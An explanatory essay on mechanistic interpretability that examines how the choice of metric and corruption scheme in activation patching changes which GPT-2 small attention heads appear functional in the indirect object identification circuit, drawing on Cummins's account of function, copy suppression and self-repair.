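# How the choice of metric and corrupted inputs changes which neural network components count as functional

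## What a circuit is and what it means to say a component has a function

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Training sets the weights that govern this computation, and no engineer writes down the steps that lead from a given text to a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those steps. Researchers look for the parts of a network that are "causally responsible for specific behaviors" (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) and then describe what each part does. These descriptions are claims about function, and researchers have begun to use AI agents to make them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs an agent to observe each component, test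 a hypothesis about its role, and then give it a "functional role tag from a fixed taxonomy".

Evidence that a component has a function usually comes from intervention. A researcher changes the component's activity while the network processes a prompt and measures how the output changes. The researcher has to choose which prompts to use, what to replace the component's normal activity with, and which metric to apply to the output. Different choices can make different components look functional, even in the same network on nominally the same task.

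### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of that token position's residual stream, a vector that each layer updates. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information from one position to another, while an MLP works on one position at a time. Both take their input from the stream and add their output to it, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and showed that the heads within a layer act independently, each adding its own term to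 the sum. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a single logit means little on its own. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

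A component acts on logits roughly by addition, except that layer normalisation rescales activations just before the unembedding. But its effect on a probability depends on what the other components have contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

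### The task and the circuit

Much of the evidence concerns one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model has to continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the second clause. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so whether the model counts as good or mediocre at the task depends on which of these metrics is used.

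Wang and colleagues describe how the model does this by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and the edges are the connections through which one component takes another's output as input. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. If the circuit alone comes close to the full model's performance, they call it faithful.

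### Activation patching

An activation is the vector a component outputs for a particular prompt. Activation patching means replacing it with the same component's activation from a different run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks the method into three runs of the model, which go as follows on the IOI sentence.

1. In the clean run the model processes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the researcher saves the output of every head. The right completion is "Mary".
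2. In the corrupted run the model processes "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". One name has changed, and the right completion is now "John".
3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run. Every later component then computes from the altered stream.

If the prediction moves back towards "Mary", the head was carrying information that distinguishes the two sentences. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows how much patching each one changes the prediction.

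A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the version above denoising, and they stress that the two test different things. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B supply the right signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run achieves nothing, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring either A or B is enough, and corrupting just one has no effect because the other still supplies the right signal. An experimenter who patches one component at a time will therefore miss A and B in the first case if they only denoise, and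 in the second case if they only noise.

### Three scores

"Moves back towards Mary" needs a number. Zhang and Nanda compare three, each defined as a gap between the patched and the corrupted run.

- Probability: P_patched(Mary) − P_corrupted(Mary).
- Logit difference: write LD for logit(Mary) − logit(John). The effect is (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).
- KL divergence: for any run with output distribution P, compute D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ_t P_clean(t) · log[P_clean(t) / P(t)], summing over all tokens. The effect is D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched).

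The division in the logit-difference formula scales the result so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, a patch that gives the two names equal logits scores 0.5. KL divergence is zero only when two distributions agree on every token, so it also measures changes in the probabilities of tokens other than the two names.

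Heimersheim and Nanda catalogue the limitations of each score. Logit difference does not detect a component that raises the logits of both names equally, which is useful for studying the choice between them. It can also rise when a patch merely damages the network. In the corrupted run the model strongly favours "John", so a patch that flattens its predictions will lower the logit of "John" and look like a partial recovery of "Mary". Probability does not separate a component that favours "Mary" over "John" from one that favours names in general. KL divergence increases with any departure from the clean output, whether it makes the answer better or worse, so it also tracks variation the researcher may not care about.

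### What goes in place of the original

The other main choice is the corruption scheme, the rule for producing the altered input or activation. Six are common:

- Swap a key token for a similar one, as with the second "John" above (symmetric token replacement).
- Fill the template with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the office, Naomi gave a book to", so that neither earlier name is the right answer.
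- Add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens.
- Set a component's activation to zero (zero ablation).
- Set it to its average over some reference set of prompts (mean ablation).
- Replace it with its activation on one other prompt (resample ablation).

Ablation means replacing an activation to remove the information in it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count patching from a corrupted prompt as one form of ablation. Zero ablation removes all the information, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual average. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over ordinary sentences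 would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which is a clue to the answer.

Corrupted prompts allow finer contrasts still. Heimersheim and Nanda start from "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and list what different changes of name bring out:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What a patching effect then traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | where the model represents which names occur |
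| John and Mary … Mary | the identity and the position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary | its identity but not its position, which stays the same |
| John and Mary … Alice | specifics of the IOI setting, such as the fact that a name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the relevant components |

A component that responds only to whether a name is repeated would show no effect in the second row, because both prompts repeat a name and so activate it equally. It could show a large effect in the fourth row. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the general trade-off in terms of precision and recall. Comparing closely matched prompts identifies components tied to one contrast but misses others that the task needs. Ablations that do not depend on the input identify more components, including some of little interest. The paper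 gives the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Removing it may hurt the choice between "is" and "are" in sentences about dogs, although the neuron has no general role in grammatical agreement.

### Cummins on functions

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave an account of function in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that fits this kind of research well, where a head is said to *have the function* of copying a name or suppressing one. On his account, naming a part's function helps to explain how the system containing it can do what it does. He was arguing against the view, common at the time, that naming the function explains why the part is there.

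His definition makes a part's function relative to an analysis A of some capacity ψ of the containing system s. A part x functions as a φ in s, relative to A, if and only if x is capable of φ-ing in s and A "appropriately and adequately accounts for" the capacity of s to ψ, partly by appeal to the capacity of x to φ. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, because the heart's pumping is part of how that analysis explains the transport. People leave the background analysis unstated because it is nearly always the same one.

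Cummins deliberately makes the definition relative. He gives the example of an assembly line that makes several products. Something a worker can do may be irrelevant to the line's capacity to make one product but be the worker's function with respect to another, even though nothing about the worker has changed. He also thinks "the heart functions as a noise-maker", which sounds wrong in physiology, would sound natural in an analysis of a psychological disposition that depended on the sound of the heartbeat.

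Cummins holds that the value of a functional analysis is a matter of degree. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different from it in kind, and when the organisation of the parts explains more of that capacity. Explaining circulatory noise as the sum of the organs' noises meets none of these criteria, so he finds talk of functions there strained and pointless.

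A part also doesn't have to be indispensable to have a function. The left kidney removes waste from the blood even though a person with a healthy right kidney could live without it. Similarly, finding no effect from noising a single head does not show that the head has no function, since another head may be compensating for it.

Applying the definition to neural networks is an interpretive step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) comes close to taking it, citing Cummins among others for the idea that an internal state can represent something by occupying the right causal role in a working system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) mentions explanation by functional role, with the heart as its example, but takes the field's real aim to be mechanistic explanation, an account of how organised interactions among parts produce a phenomenon. Still, the terms are easy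 to match to a neural network. The system s is the model, x is a head or an MLP, and the containing capacity ψ is whatever the experiment treats as doing the task.

Researchers fix that capacity through the set-up, often without spelling it out. The prompts determine when the model counts as exercising it: for IOI, on sentences from a certain set of templates. The corrupted inputs supply the contrast, for instance this name rather than that one, or a repeated name rather than none. And the metric settles what counts as exercising the capacity at all. Under logit difference it is preferring "Mary" to "John"; under probability it is saying "Mary"; under KL divergence it is reproducing the model's entire distribution over next tokens. Mueller and colleagues give a general formula for the effect of a component z that makes the dependence explicit:

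IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The letter x now stands for the input, m is the metric, z₁ is the component's normal activation, and z₂ is the value the researcher replaces it with. Changing m, x or z₂ changes the quantity the formula describes.

Suppose a head raises the logits of both names by the same amount. If a researcher sets its output to zero, the probability of "Mary" falls but the logit difference doesn't change. As with the worker on the assembly line, the head's contribution depends on the capacity in question: it contributes to the capacity to say "Mary" but not to the capacity to prefer "Mary" to "John". If the researcher instead patches between the two sentences with swapped names, none of the three scores changes, because the head's output is the same in both runs.

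An experiment can fix the capacity ψ in the definition without fixing the analysis A, because a patching effect shows that a component makes a difference but not what the component does to make it. Mace (2025) describes the same problem in experiments on brain circuits, arguing that it is hard to ascribe functions to the circuits' parts because researchers lack fine enough control over their interventions and cannot narrow down the candidate functions enough.

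### Why results might shift

Suppose two experiments on one model disagree about which components matter. There are three ways to explain it.

Two experiments with conflicting results may have tested different capacities, in which case both results can be right. Miller and colleagues take this view of circuits in general, arguing that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

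Two experiments may also disagree because of a faulty measurement, when both concern the same capacity and at least one gives a wrong result. Gaussian noise may cause such errors because it can give the network inputs unlike any it normally handles, making components behave as they never would on real text. Another error of this kind is mistaking a damaging patch for a recovery because it improves the logit difference.

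The remaining possibility is that several circuits fit equally well, so even sound measurements of the same capacity do not single out one set of components. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data, under given assumptions, allow only one value for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies that standard to interpretability and reports cases that do not meet it because multiple circuits replicate a model's behaviour with zero error.

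## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject at the end of a certain kind of sentence. They traced this capacity to 26 attention heads, sorted the heads into seven classes and gave each class a role. Two classes fit this account poorly, because negative name movers lower the score that defines the capacity and backup name movers do little until a researcher disables other heads. Both classes seem easier to explain if we study a different capacity.

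### Fixing the capacity

Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Each of the 15 templates comes in two orders, with the subject named first or second in the opening clause. Every inserted word is a single token, so each position holds the same kind of word in every sentence built from one template. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the subject John occurs twice, Mary is the indirect object, and the model predicts the next token from the final one, "to".

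The score is the logit difference between the two names, averaged over these sentences. To disable a head, the researchers replace its output with its average over "ABC" sentences, which have three unrelated names. They compute a separate average for each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. They also tried setting outputs to zero, but this gave noisy results.

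An average over all these sentences hides a lot of variation. In the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on every sentence that the original lists allow in one of the two orders, about 9 million, and found that it fails on a noticeable fraction of the names, including Lisa. Measured accuracy also depends on the criterion for success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on IOI at roughly 80%, whereas Wang and colleagues, who compared only the two names, found that the model ranked the right one higher on 99.3% of prompts. A stricter criterion, such as requiring the model to rank "Mary" above every other token in the vocabulary, would give a lower figure.

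### One sentence through the circuit

An attention head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position. The head's output is the sum of these values, weighted by attention. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

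Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, which isolates one head's influence on a chosen target. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replacing the head's output with its output from the matching ABC sentence and holding every other attention head at its normal output. They recorded the input this gave the target, then ran the IOI sentence again with only the target's input replaced by the recorded one. The resulting drop in logit difference measures the head's effect through the target, excluding any influence that reaches the target through other heads. When the target is the logits, the drop measures the head's direct effect.

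Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, had large positive direct effects. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. The researchers targeted the queries of those heads next, and continued back towards the input. The classes are easier to follow in the order the model computes them.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and", after the first "John" | the first "John" |
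| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | "and", after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | the second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | "to" | varies from head to head |

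The previous-token heads record in the residual stream at "and" that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to "and", the token right after it, because it is marked as following "John". Both types of head pass on the approximate position of the first "John".

At "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this information from the second "John", to which they pay an average attention of 0.51. They write it into the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John". To find out what the signal contains, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. Some alterations changed which name was repeated and others changed where its first occurrence stood. The logit difference came close to

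2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

where S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for the original name, a random name or the other name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. So the heads carry both kinds of information, and position counts for more than twice as much as identity. Inverting both took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so that the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

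With attention to "John" inhibited, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" (with an average attention probability of 0.59) and raise her logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

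Wang and colleagues also examined some of these heads outside the task by running the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time it appeared and raised that token's logit, the behaviour that earlier researchers named induction heads for. In the IOI sentence, this would raise the logit of "and" after the second "John", which does not help the model choose a recipient. Later heads use the same output as a pointer to the first "John". On Cummins's definition, then, head 5.5 has one function relative to an analysis of how the model continues repeated sequences and a different one relative to an analysis of how it picks a recipient. The researchers did not investigate how the induction heads produce the pointer,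 so how it works is less certain.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if its average logit difference, measured with every head outside the circuit ablated, is close to the whole model's. The whole model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit retains 87% of the score. Miller and colleagues later got other figures for the same circuit by changing the ablation.

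A "naïve" circuit of 13 heads also matches the model closely, with a gap of only 0.1. It leaves out all the negative and backup name movers and the three less clear-cut members of the duplicate-token and induction classes. Faithfulness alone would give no reason to include these other 13 heads.

The argument for including them rests on completeness, which concerns how the circuit behaves under further damage. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and either can produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that mentions only that one misses half of what the model does. Removing the known circuit from the model exposes the problem, because the model carries on. The general criterion is that for every subset K of the circuit,

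|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small: taking the same heads out of the circuit and out of the model should leave them performing alike.

The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes. The 26-head circuit had small gaps on these, and the naïve circuit did visibly worse. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, nearly all of the model's original logit difference, and the naïve circuit did about equally badly. One of these sets, heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, spans three classes. The researchers could not say what such sets had in common, and the 26-head circuit does not account for how the model behaves without them.

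Minimality is meant to exclude passengers. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v makes a sizeable difference once K is already gone:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Every head passed if the threshold is 1% of the original logit difference, though some passed narrowly. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 changed the score from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers had removed all the name movers and negative name movers. Because the criterion uses the absolute value of the change, a head can also pass by lowering the score. The negative name movers do this, as expected, but so does name mover 9.6. When 9.9 and 10.0 had already been removed, removing 9.6 as well raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Passing the test therefore shows that a head makes a difference in some damaged version of the circuit, but not that it helps the intact model choose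 "Mary".

### What the choices leave out

The model also has to predict that the next word is a name. "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" could continue with "the" or "him", and the model's average probability of 49% for the right name shows that it gives such continuations substantial probability. None of the circuit's 26 heads has the function of making a name likely.

Every ABC sentence shares its template with an IOI sentence, and both call for a name at the end. A head that raises the logits of all names equally at the final "to" would do so in both, so ablating it by substituting its average output over ABC sentences would change almost nothing. Such a head also has no direct effect on the logit difference, since it raises both names' logits by the same amount. To count it as functional, a researcher would have to change both the ablation and the metric, for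 instance by averaging over unrelated text and measuring the probability of "Mary".

Wang and colleagues stated part of this explicitly, giving the fact that a head is outputting a name as an example of what the averaging preserves. Their reference sentences share templates with the original prompts, which keeps out any head that only predicts "some name", but never repeat a name, which brings the duplicate-token heads into the circuit. Which heads belong to the circuit therefore depends partly on how the two sets of prompts differ.

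The circuit also includes all the MLPs by default, because the researchers never ablated them when testing it. Removing MLPs one at a time did little damage, except for the first, whose removal reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing all the later MLPs together also reversed the sign, giving a logit difference of −1.1. The later MLPs clearly contribute to the choice of name, but the researchers' account covers only attention heads, so it doesn't explain what these MLPs do.

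### Negative name movers and head 10.7

The circuit's logit difference is 4.07 with both negative name movers removed, but only 3.13 if head 10.7 is kept. Head 10.7 therefore hinders the capacity to prefer "Mary" to "John", and it is hard to see how its suppression of "Mary" could be part of an explanation of that capacity. Whether a patching experiment identifies the head depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues guessed that such heads help the model "hedge", since a confident wrong prediction produces a high loss in training.

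In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data, to find out what the head is useful for. The head's function now depends on how it contributes to predicting ordinary text. They describe a three-step mechanism, illustrated by the sentence "All's fair in love and war". After "and", components in earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right answer, "war", more probable.

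The first evidence is behavioural. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which account for half of its benefit to the model's loss (the penalty that training minimises, here the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token). In 80% of the sample, a token from earlier in the text met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions when the head received its input, among the two tokens to which the head attended most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

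The second piece of evidence comes from the weights, without running the model on text. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends only to that token, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall furthest. Many of the exceptions are words like "of" and "the", which give little information about what will recur. When the model is predicting a single token, the head matches that same token better than any other in 95.72% of cases. These calculations idealise the head's input, and the researchers found that on real text its attention also depends on other information.

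For the third, McDougall and colleagues stripped the head of everything except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived. They compared the resulting output distribution with the normal one using KL divergence, and did the same after replacing the head's direct contribution with its mean:

effect explained = 1 − D_stripped / D_mean

The stripped-down version of head 10.7 keeps only the downward push on attended tokens, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly. Averaged over OpenWebText, it preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Each of these two restrictions, applied separately, also preserves more than half the effect of many other heads, so a score above 50% is not distinctive, but 10.7 scored higher than any other head when the two were combined. A stricter test, which rebuilt the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone,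 recovered 25%. This rose to 61% after the researchers allowed for similar words such as plurals and fitted two adjustable parameters for each token.

The percentage also depends on the metric. Measured by loss instead of KL divergence, copy suppression explains 82% of the head's average effect. But good and bad effects cancel in that average. When the researchers counted the size of each change regardless of its direction, the share fell to 45%. They also found that 10.7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, as do most heads in the last three layers. So even the broad claim that the head's job is copy suppression depends on whether the goal is to explain the model's output distribution, the head's average effect on loss, or every change in loss.

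Head 10.7 behaves the same way in IOI as it does elsewhere. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, and 10.7 suppresses that prediction, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the input the head receives from the name movers with input from ABC sentences, it attended about equally to the two names. The head lowers the score on IOI only because the copied word is always right there, and it would raise the score on a benchmark where copying was usually a mistake.

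*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports something close to that reversal. It tracks how models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters choose between a correct name and a repeated one during training. The mature models contain heads that attend to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lower its logit, which helps because that name is the wrong answer. These heads develop later than copying does.

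The order of development also bears on why copy-suppressing heads form. McDougall and colleagues consider three possibilities: that the heads restrain overconfidence, that they correct naive copying by earlier heads, and that they offset a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The calibration results favour the first. Removing 10.7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be incidental, and that the reason a head forms may differ from the main way it lowers loss in the finished model. Suppression develops after copying, as the second theory would predict, but this does not rule out the first. In the toy model studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), however, a copy-suppressing head works in parallel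 with the copying head and cannot read its output, so it is harder to describe as correcting the copying head's errors. It seems to fine-tune that head's contribution instead.

On Cummins's account, head 10.7 has the function of suppressing copies because doing so helps explain how the model predicts text, whatever training pressure produced the head. This requires choosing to analyse text prediction rather than IOI.

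### Backup name movers and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not overlooked any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads were now writing the answer. They kept the eight heads that did not already belong to another class and whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Of these, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers, 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names equally, and 11.2 favours "John".

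*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that head 10.6 already attends to "Mary" with a weight of 0.29 in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. It adds 0.21 once the name movers are removed. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) found the same pattern for whole groups of heads, using 240 combinations of ablations on a single template. The backup heads look relatively unimportant as long as the name movers are working. Ablating one head at a time is therefore likely to underestimate both groups, since other heads compensate for a missing name mover and the backups contribute little until the name movers are removed.

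Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages robustness to damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport an athlete played, and ablated entire layers by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit. Dropout is therefore not necessary for this kind of compensation, though it could still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

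Both responses also occur in IOI. After an ablation of the name movers, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress when nothing is predicting "Mary". The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traced similar changes in Pythia-410M, a larger open model, by removing ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one at a time. The backup contribution grew with each removal, and suppression fell almost to zero. But blocking only the direct input from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the signal that triggers it must travel at least partly by other routes.

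"Repair" may be the wrong word for some of this. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), the opposition between heads is already present in the undamaged model. Head 10.7 fits the description of a head that counteracts others in proportion to the input it receives. When that input shrinks, such a head counteracts them less, and no part of the network needs to detect the damage.

Some compensation does not involve later heads or MLPs at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it across ordinary training text in several families of models. They define self-repair as

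Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the actual change in the right answer's logit after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found it in many heads in the later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied enormously from one token to the next, sometimes exceeding the original contribution.

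A surprising share of the apparent compensation for an ablated head came from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. A head that strongly supports the right answer usually points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. As a rough indication, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The effect depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, ablation increased the amplification on about 91% of the tokens they examined when they substituted activations from other text, 99% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zero. For another head in the same model, zero ablation could raise the logit of the right answer although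 the head had been supporting it.

Rushing and Nanda think ablation is still usable for finding circuits, because repair is imperfect and the most important heads differ so much from the rest that they still stand out. Borderline heads are more likely to be misjudged. Better measurement would not resolve a further, conceptual difficulty. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is irrelevant if later components fully compensate for its loss, or whether it is important and the compensation hides this. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that produces the output in the intact network or with the parts that take over after an ablation.

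Cummins's definition applies fairly directly to the name movers. Head 9.9 has the function of copying "Mary" because its copying is part of how the intact model gets the answer, just as a kidney has a function even if the other kidney could cope alone. The definition is harder to apply to the backup heads. In the intact model, 10.6 contributes only a little to choosing "Mary". It contributes more when the name movers are removed, but the model never runs without them outside an experiment. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of robustness puzzling for that reason, and conjectured that it might be useful during training.

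A simpler possible explanation is that several heads can respond to the same cue that a name needs copying, and the first to respond removes the cue for the others. On IOI prompts, heads in layers 9 and 10 happen to respond first. When Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on more general text, they found the backup heads moving names with nothing ablated. The heads also did so on IOI prompts when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. If this explanation is right, "backup" describes the order in which these heads respond on IOI prompts, and they are also name movers when judged by their capacity to predict names in ordinary text.

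## The same attention heads under three metrics and two kinds of corruption

How important the negative and backup name movers look depends on which capacity a researcher wants to explain. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 small six times for heads important to the IOI task, using each of three metrics with each of two corruption schemes. Only four heads turned up in all six searches.

### Six searches for one circuit

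Zhang and Nanda ran each search on 500 IOI prompts and corrupted only the second "John". They either swapped it for "Mary" or kept the word and added Gaussian noise to its embedding. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time, at every position. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations away from the mean effect of all heads. A positive effect means that restoring the head brings back some of the original behaviour, and a negative effect means that it moves the model further from that behaviour.

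| Corruption and metric | Duplicate token | Induction | S-inhibition | Name mover | Negative name mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, logit difference | none | 5.5 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swap, probability | none | 5.5 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swap, KL divergence | none | 5.5 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, logit difference | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
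| Noise, probability | 3.0; also 0.10, with a negative effect | 5.5 | 7.9, 8.6 | none | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise, KL divergence | 0.10, with a negative effect | 5.5 | 7.9, 8.6 | none | 10.7, 11.10 |

The six searches in the table found only heads from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues identified. Together they found just nine of the 26, and none found name movers 9.6 or 10.0. Zhang and Nanda conclude that Wang and colleagues needed both path patching and a lot of manual inspection to find the whole circuit.

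The choice of metric changes which heads are detected much more with noise than with swapped names, where it affects only head 11.10. With logit difference as the metric, changing the corruption affects only head 3.0. The results for the two corruptions differ most under probability, where only four of the nine heads detected with either corruption are detected with both.

A list of detected heads can exaggerate these differences, because the cut-off depends on the spread of effects across the whole model. A few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation, so another head can drop off the list even if its own effect hasn't changed. A head that misses the cut-off can still have an effect. In the one search that left out head 11.10, its effect was about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean.

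### A head that favours names in general

A toy example shows how the three metrics can disagree about a single head. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and their logits on the clean prompt are 3 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for "the". One head adds 2 to the logits of both names. The table compares the effects of removing this head and removing a head that adds 2 to "Mary" alone.

| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | P(Mary) | KL divergence from clean |
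|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Without the head that favours both names | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Without the head that favours "Mary" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The KL divergence in the second row, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

0.705 · ln(0.705/0.265) + 0.035 · ln(0.035/0.013) + 0.259 · ln(0.259/0.721) ≈ 0.690 + 0.034 − 0.265 ≈ 0.46

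Under both probability and KL divergence, the two heads matter a great deal and by about the same amount. Under logit difference, the head that favours both names has no effect, while the head that favours "Mary" accounts for two thirds of the score.

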